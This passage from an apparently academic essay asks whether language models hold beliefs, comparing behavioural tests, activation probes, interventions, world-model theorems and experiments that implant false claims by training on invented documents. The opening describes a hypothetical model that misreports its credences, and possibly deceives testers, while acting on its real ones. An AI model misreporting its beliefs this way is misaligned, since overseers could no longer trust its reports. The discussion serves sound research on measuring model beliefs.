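None of these tests can establish that a model reports its beliefs honestly. Suppose a model treats patients when its credence that they are ill is at least 50%, but always states half that credence. It then starts treating at a stated probability of 25%. Halving every number loses no information and keeps the numbers in the same order, so the model could meet both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions. A tester who trusted its reports would conclude that it considers a missed illness three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when it actually considers them equally bad.

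A tester could expose this simple kind of misreporting by setting the gains and losses. If the model's real credence is 40% but it states 20%, it would accept a bet that wins 2 or loses 1, even though its stated credence is well below the break-even point of one third. But a model that also adjusted its decisions to fit the false numbers would pass this test too. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it, and they say that a sophisticated model could pass while deceiving the tester.

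A pass also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. Most of these experiments involve single decisions about a question with two possible answers. A model that acts consistently on its probabilities in those decisions might not do so over a long task that requires it to gather evidence and revise its plans.

How much the remaining doubt matters depends on what a belief is. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results come close to showing that capable models have beliefs, at least about the kinds of question tested, though Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs is useful for prediction. Someone who thinks that a belief must be an internal state with content can accept all these results and still ask whether anything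 in the model's activations corresponds to z.

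## Checking beliefs inferred from behaviour against internal states

Smolin and Wilder's latent belief z could predict a model's answers well even if no activation encodes it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

### Two programs with the same 16 answers

Two programs could give the same answers to the 16 prompts about a patient who may have kidney disease. One stores a single probability, 15%, and works out every answer from it. It gives 15% as a number, 0 to 20% as a range and "unlikely" in words. It screens the patient if the break-even probability is 5% or 10% but not if it is 20% or 33.3%, whether the prompt describes a bet, a threshold or how bad each error would be. The last prompt gives no odds, so the program applies a 10% threshold and screens. The other program stores no probability, only a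 table of the same 16 answers.

The 16 answers are not enough to distinguish the two programs, but a new prompt could be. If the break-even probability is 12%, the program with the stored probability screens the patient, while the table has no entry for that case. Intervening on the programs would also distinguish them. Raising the stored probability to 25% changes five answers together: the number, the range and the three decisions with a break-even point of 20%, whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one answer.

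A longer table could cover the new prompt too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. No conversation within that length could reveal that the machine was only looking up its replies, so a tester would have to look inside it.

A language model can't have a table for patients it has never encountered. A more realistic alternative to a stored probability is that the model runs 16 separate calculations, each going directly from the patient's details to one answer. The answers would mostly agree, even for new patients, because they depend on the same details. But no single internal state would represent the belief behind them all.

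Smolin and Wilder have some evidence against this alternative. They fitted rules to decisions under two descriptions, such as bets and thresholds, and used them to predict decisions under the third. The predictions were highly accurate for the most capable models. We would expect this accuracy if a single state guided all the decisions, but separate calculations would also produce it if each were good enough.

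### Whether a belief needs a vehicle

Interpretationists would say that Block's machine has beliefs if attributing them predicts its replies well enough. Smolin and Wilder take their definition of this view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an early version from Daniel Dennett, for whom anything predictable in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Levinstein explain that on this view a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. The system's internal states are not directly relevant to what it believes or desires.

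Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this with *representationalism*, which they associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right causal role. The program with the stored probability might meet this condition, but the table doesn't, because none of its entries affects more than one answer.

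A good argument for representationalism is that a shared state explains why the answers agree. In the table, they agree only because whoever wrote it made them agree. An interpretationist can reply that we attribute beliefs to people without knowing how their brains store them, and would not stop if neuroscientists found that the storage was untidy. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, add that language models sometimes invent names for new things and use the names to refer to them, which seems to call for beliefs whatever the mechanism. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain this, but merely passing on the meanings of existing text would not.

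We can predict a model's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it without accepting that those beliefs are real. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that talk of beliefs and desires is useful for predicting language models, but treats those beliefs and desires as belonging to fictional characters that the models generate. Similarly, a reader can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do next without thinking that anyone has Holmes's beliefs.

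Unstable behaviour is a problem for both interpretationists and representationalists. If a small change of wording changes what a model does, neither a simple set of beliefs nor a stable internal state seems to guide it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in reply that each conversation could involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model could have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe.

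In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein says that he and Lederman assign beliefs roughly to individual conversations. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that the same model reaches different probabilities through different reasoning. On this view, a tester would therefore look for the internal state that carries a belief within one conversation instead of averaging over many.

A vehicle could also be in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish beliefs stored in a model's weights from those active in its activations while it processes a prompt. A model discussing cookery may have no activation about Lyon, but its weights still enable it to say where Lyon is. Editing an activation tests only active beliefs.

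Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers have complete access to the internals of language models. But researchers can't identify a belief through access alone. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that research on internal states also needs behavioural evidence. This seems right, since Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires an internal state to affect what the model does.

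The dispute matters most when someone wants to do more than predict behaviour. To correct a model's estimate of a patient's risk, an engineer could change one number in the first program but would have to find and change many entries in the table. Similarly, monitoring a belief through activations requires an activation that encodes it.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something close to the claim that a sufficiently capable system must have the right internal state. Their theorem concerns an agent that pursues goals in an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent observes the state fully and does not choose at random.

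The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as the steps of a repair, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

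|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501. Even an agent that often fails reveals an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot must press a red or a blue button and then push a sticky door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses whichever button gives it the better chance. If it switches from blue to red when k reaches about 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes. We can infer this number from the robot's choices, much as we can infer a person's credence from their bets.

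Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that are less general, see only part of their environment, or act partly at random.

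The theorem guarantees that a world model can be recovered from the agent's choices, but not that the model is a separate state inside the agent. An enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem's conditions. Similarly, a table of the distances between four towns determines their layout without containing a map. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one, for example to plan.

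They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. Most tests of language models' beliefs involve single decisions, so the theorem gives no guarantee about those tests.

A variant of the theorem comes closer to describing belief. If an agent performs nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. This requires less than Savage's theorem, since the agent need not rank every option. But it assumes that the agent has a model, and a representationalist wants to find out whether it does.

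### Orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planetary orbits to test whether a network that makes accurate predictions contains the theory a scientist would use to make them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

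Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had found this law, a little extra training should have been enough to teach it to output forces. The team gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its output. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the team trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

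An observer who assumed that the network applied Newton's law would predict its outputs for orbits almost perfectly but its outputs for forces badly. The assumption fails on new tasks, just as the table of 16 answers fails on a new bet.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what was in the activations before the extra training. Vafa and colleagues' "inductive bias probe" measures how a network generalises after learning from a small new dataset, and does not read its activations. TaxiGPT is a reason for caution, since its activations contained a better map than its routes suggested. The network's design may also matter. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into its architecture. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed.

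Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it to output the board after a series of moves. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. This suggests that the original training had rewarded the network for tracking whatever determines the next legal move, which can be less than the whole board.

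### The same picture from different networks

Vafa and colleagues could expose flaws in their network by giving it a new task. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks for which no new input would have revealed anything more. Each network produces one picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every pixel. Each unit's activation also varies across the picture, so the team could display every unit as a separate picture.

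One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing what it computes, then trained another network in the usual way to produce the same skull. The outputs matched, but the units were organised very differently. The bred network was closer to having one component for each regularity in the picture. The trained network had what they call a *fractured entangled representation*, in which several disconnected pieces did what one could have done and also affected unrelated parts of the picture.

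The difference showed up when the team varied individual weights. The bred network was much better at producing meaningful variations of the skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the general point that two representations can be equivalent under all observations and still differ under intervention.

These are tiny networks that each generate a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues call the comparison with language models a rough analogy. The result shows that networks can behave identically but differ internally. It does not show how often large models are fractured. Freeborn proposes that fractured understanding is common in deep learning, and that a model's competence is spread over fragments that each work well in a limited area. If so, a model's bets and its stated probabilities could depend on different fragments, even if they agreed in every case tested.

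### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can compare behavioural and internal evidence more directly when they know which belief a model is supposed to have. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared asserting a claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights linked to the claim, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim was true.

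The team tested whether the model used each claim without a reminder. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged each claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They then compared the model's activations for implanted claims with those for true statements, partly with linear probes.

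| Method | Used in related tasks | Survived challenges | Activations resembled those for true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Mostly | Often not | No |
| Editing weights | Mostly not | No | No |
| Training on documents | Mostly | Mostly | Often |

The model with the persuasive prompt is the most informative case. It acted as if it believed the claim in related tasks, but its activations were unlike those for true statements, and it often gave up the claim under pressure. A tester who had looked only at the related tasks would have been too quick to attribute the belief to it. Block's machine is a poor comparison because further behavioural testing also exposed the problem in this model.

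Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called the law false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated it. An interpretationist will find it hard to say what this model believes about gravity. A representationalist might suspect that the model stores both the old and new laws and that the prompt determines which one is activated, although the experiment did not establish this.

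The agreement between the probes and the challenges is encouraging, but it does not show that the model used the states the probes read. The team compared activations but did not change a belief inside the model and check whether all the related answers changed too.

### Why true labels are not enough

Researchers could train a probe to predict from a model's activations which patients are ill, and compare its estimates with z. But even a very accurate probe might not measure the model's belief, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, the labels used to train it bring in outside information.

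Suppose a model's activations encode a patient's age and blood pressure, but the model bases all its decisions on age. Researchers train a probe on the activations to predict patients' true diagnoses, and it learns that both matter. For a young patient with high blood pressure, the probe gives a 50% chance of illness, while every decision the model makes fits a belief of 20%. The probe learned from the diagnoses how to combine the evidence in the activations, so its output doesn't show that the model secretly believes 50%. Richens and colleagues also warn that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

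True labels are least helpful for training a probe where the model is wrong. If the model mistakenly treats a symptom as harmless, a probe trained on them learns to correct the mistake. This improves its predictions of illness but may make it a less accurate measure of what the model believes.

One remedy is to use the model's own answers as labels. Lee also did this in the study of contradictions and paradoxes. Probes for the model's verdicts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for probes for the correct labels. The two sets of labels were quite different because the model called most of the coherent statements incoherent. The 0.92 figure is unstable because the model judged only 12 of the 85 statements coherent.

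The model's own answers also have a drawback. Lee recorded activations just before the model answered, so the probe may have detected the word the model was about to output rather than a judgement behind it. A single kind of answer can't distinguish these possibilities, but many kinds might if the same internal state helps to determine all of them.

### A joint test

The studies above each supply part of a better test. Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from many answers without examining activations, but they suggest that behavioural work can specify what to look for inside a model. The proposal below does this for the patients with suspected kidney disease.

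1. *Infer the belief.* Estimate z for each patient from the model's stated probabilities and its bets, without using the true diagnoses. Keep the decisions based on thresholds and on the costs of errors for later.
2. *Locate it.* Fit a linear probe to read z from the activations, logit(ẑ) = w · h + b, and test it on new patients.
3. *Change it.* Move the activation just far enough along w for the probe to read a different belief, as in the test on the French towns.
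4. *Check every kind of answer.* See whether the stated probability and all the decisions, including those kept back in step 1, change by the predicted amounts.

The order of the prompt matters in step 2. In most language models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the patient's details come before the question, the activations for those details are the same whichever question follows, so a probe that reads z there cannot be detecting the answer word. A researcher can also make the same edit to those activations for every question.

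Smolin and Wilder's rules predict how often each decision should change after the edit. Suppose z rises from 15% to 25%, the slope β is 2 for every decision, and the model switches exactly at the break-even probabilities.

| Break-even probability | Chance of screening before the edit | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 11% | 31% |
| 20% | 33% | 64% |
| 10% | 72% | 90% |
| 5% | 92% | 98% |

These figures should be the same for bets, thresholds and costs of errors, and the stated probability should rise to about 25%. If only the bets change, they probably depend on a separate state. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a property that merely accompanies the belief, or the model may have a backup pathway.

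Step 2 alone proves little, even without true diagnoses, because the probe could compute z from the patient's details. The test therefore needs the intervention.

Answers could also change together for the wrong reasons. The edit might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The researcher can check this with questions on which "yes" means not screening, where the edit should make "yes" less likely. The edit might also change how the model represents the evidence instead of changing the belief. If it made the model represent a blood test result as worse than it was, every decision would change in the expected direction. The researcher should therefore also ask the model to repeat the test results, which the edit should not change. Random edits of the same size should have little effect, and edited activations should stay close to those the model produces for real patients.

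Models that reason before answering are harder to test. Researchers can have the model write its reasoning once, without asking for a probability, and ask every question after that same text, as Smolin and Wilder did. But if the text says the patient is "probably fine", later layers can recover the old belief from those words even after an edit. Researchers would then have to edit the activations across the whole passage, which risks damaging something else.

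Richens and colleagues argue that tests of this kind can be circular, because checking that an agent's behaviour adapts consistently when someone edits its supposed world model already presupposes a causal world model. The objection would succeed if researchers assumed this consistency, but here they predict it, and the prediction can fail, as it would for the table of 16 answers.

A positive result would show that the model has an internal state that guides many kinds of answer in the way a belief should. That is most of what a representationalist requires, but the state would also have to represent the patient's illness rather than a pattern in medical text. An interpretationist could attribute the belief without this result, but could use it to predict how the model would behave after an edit. If the test failed, a representationalist would have reason to doubt that the model has the belief,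 while an interpretationist could still attribute it.

### What closed models prevent

Outside researchers can carry out step 1 on closed models and test them on new kinds of question, but they cannot read or edit the models' activations. Richens and colleagues' method needs only an agent's choices, so it can work when the weights are private, but it can't locate the world model it recovers within the agent.

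Seven of the nine models that Smolin and Wilder tested, including Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, have downloadable weights, so anyone with enough computing power could attempt the full test on them. The other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, are closed. OpenAI could run the test itself or give outside researchers controlled access to the activations. Finding the state in an open model would not show that a closed model has it, because a closed model that gives the same answers might organise them differently internally.
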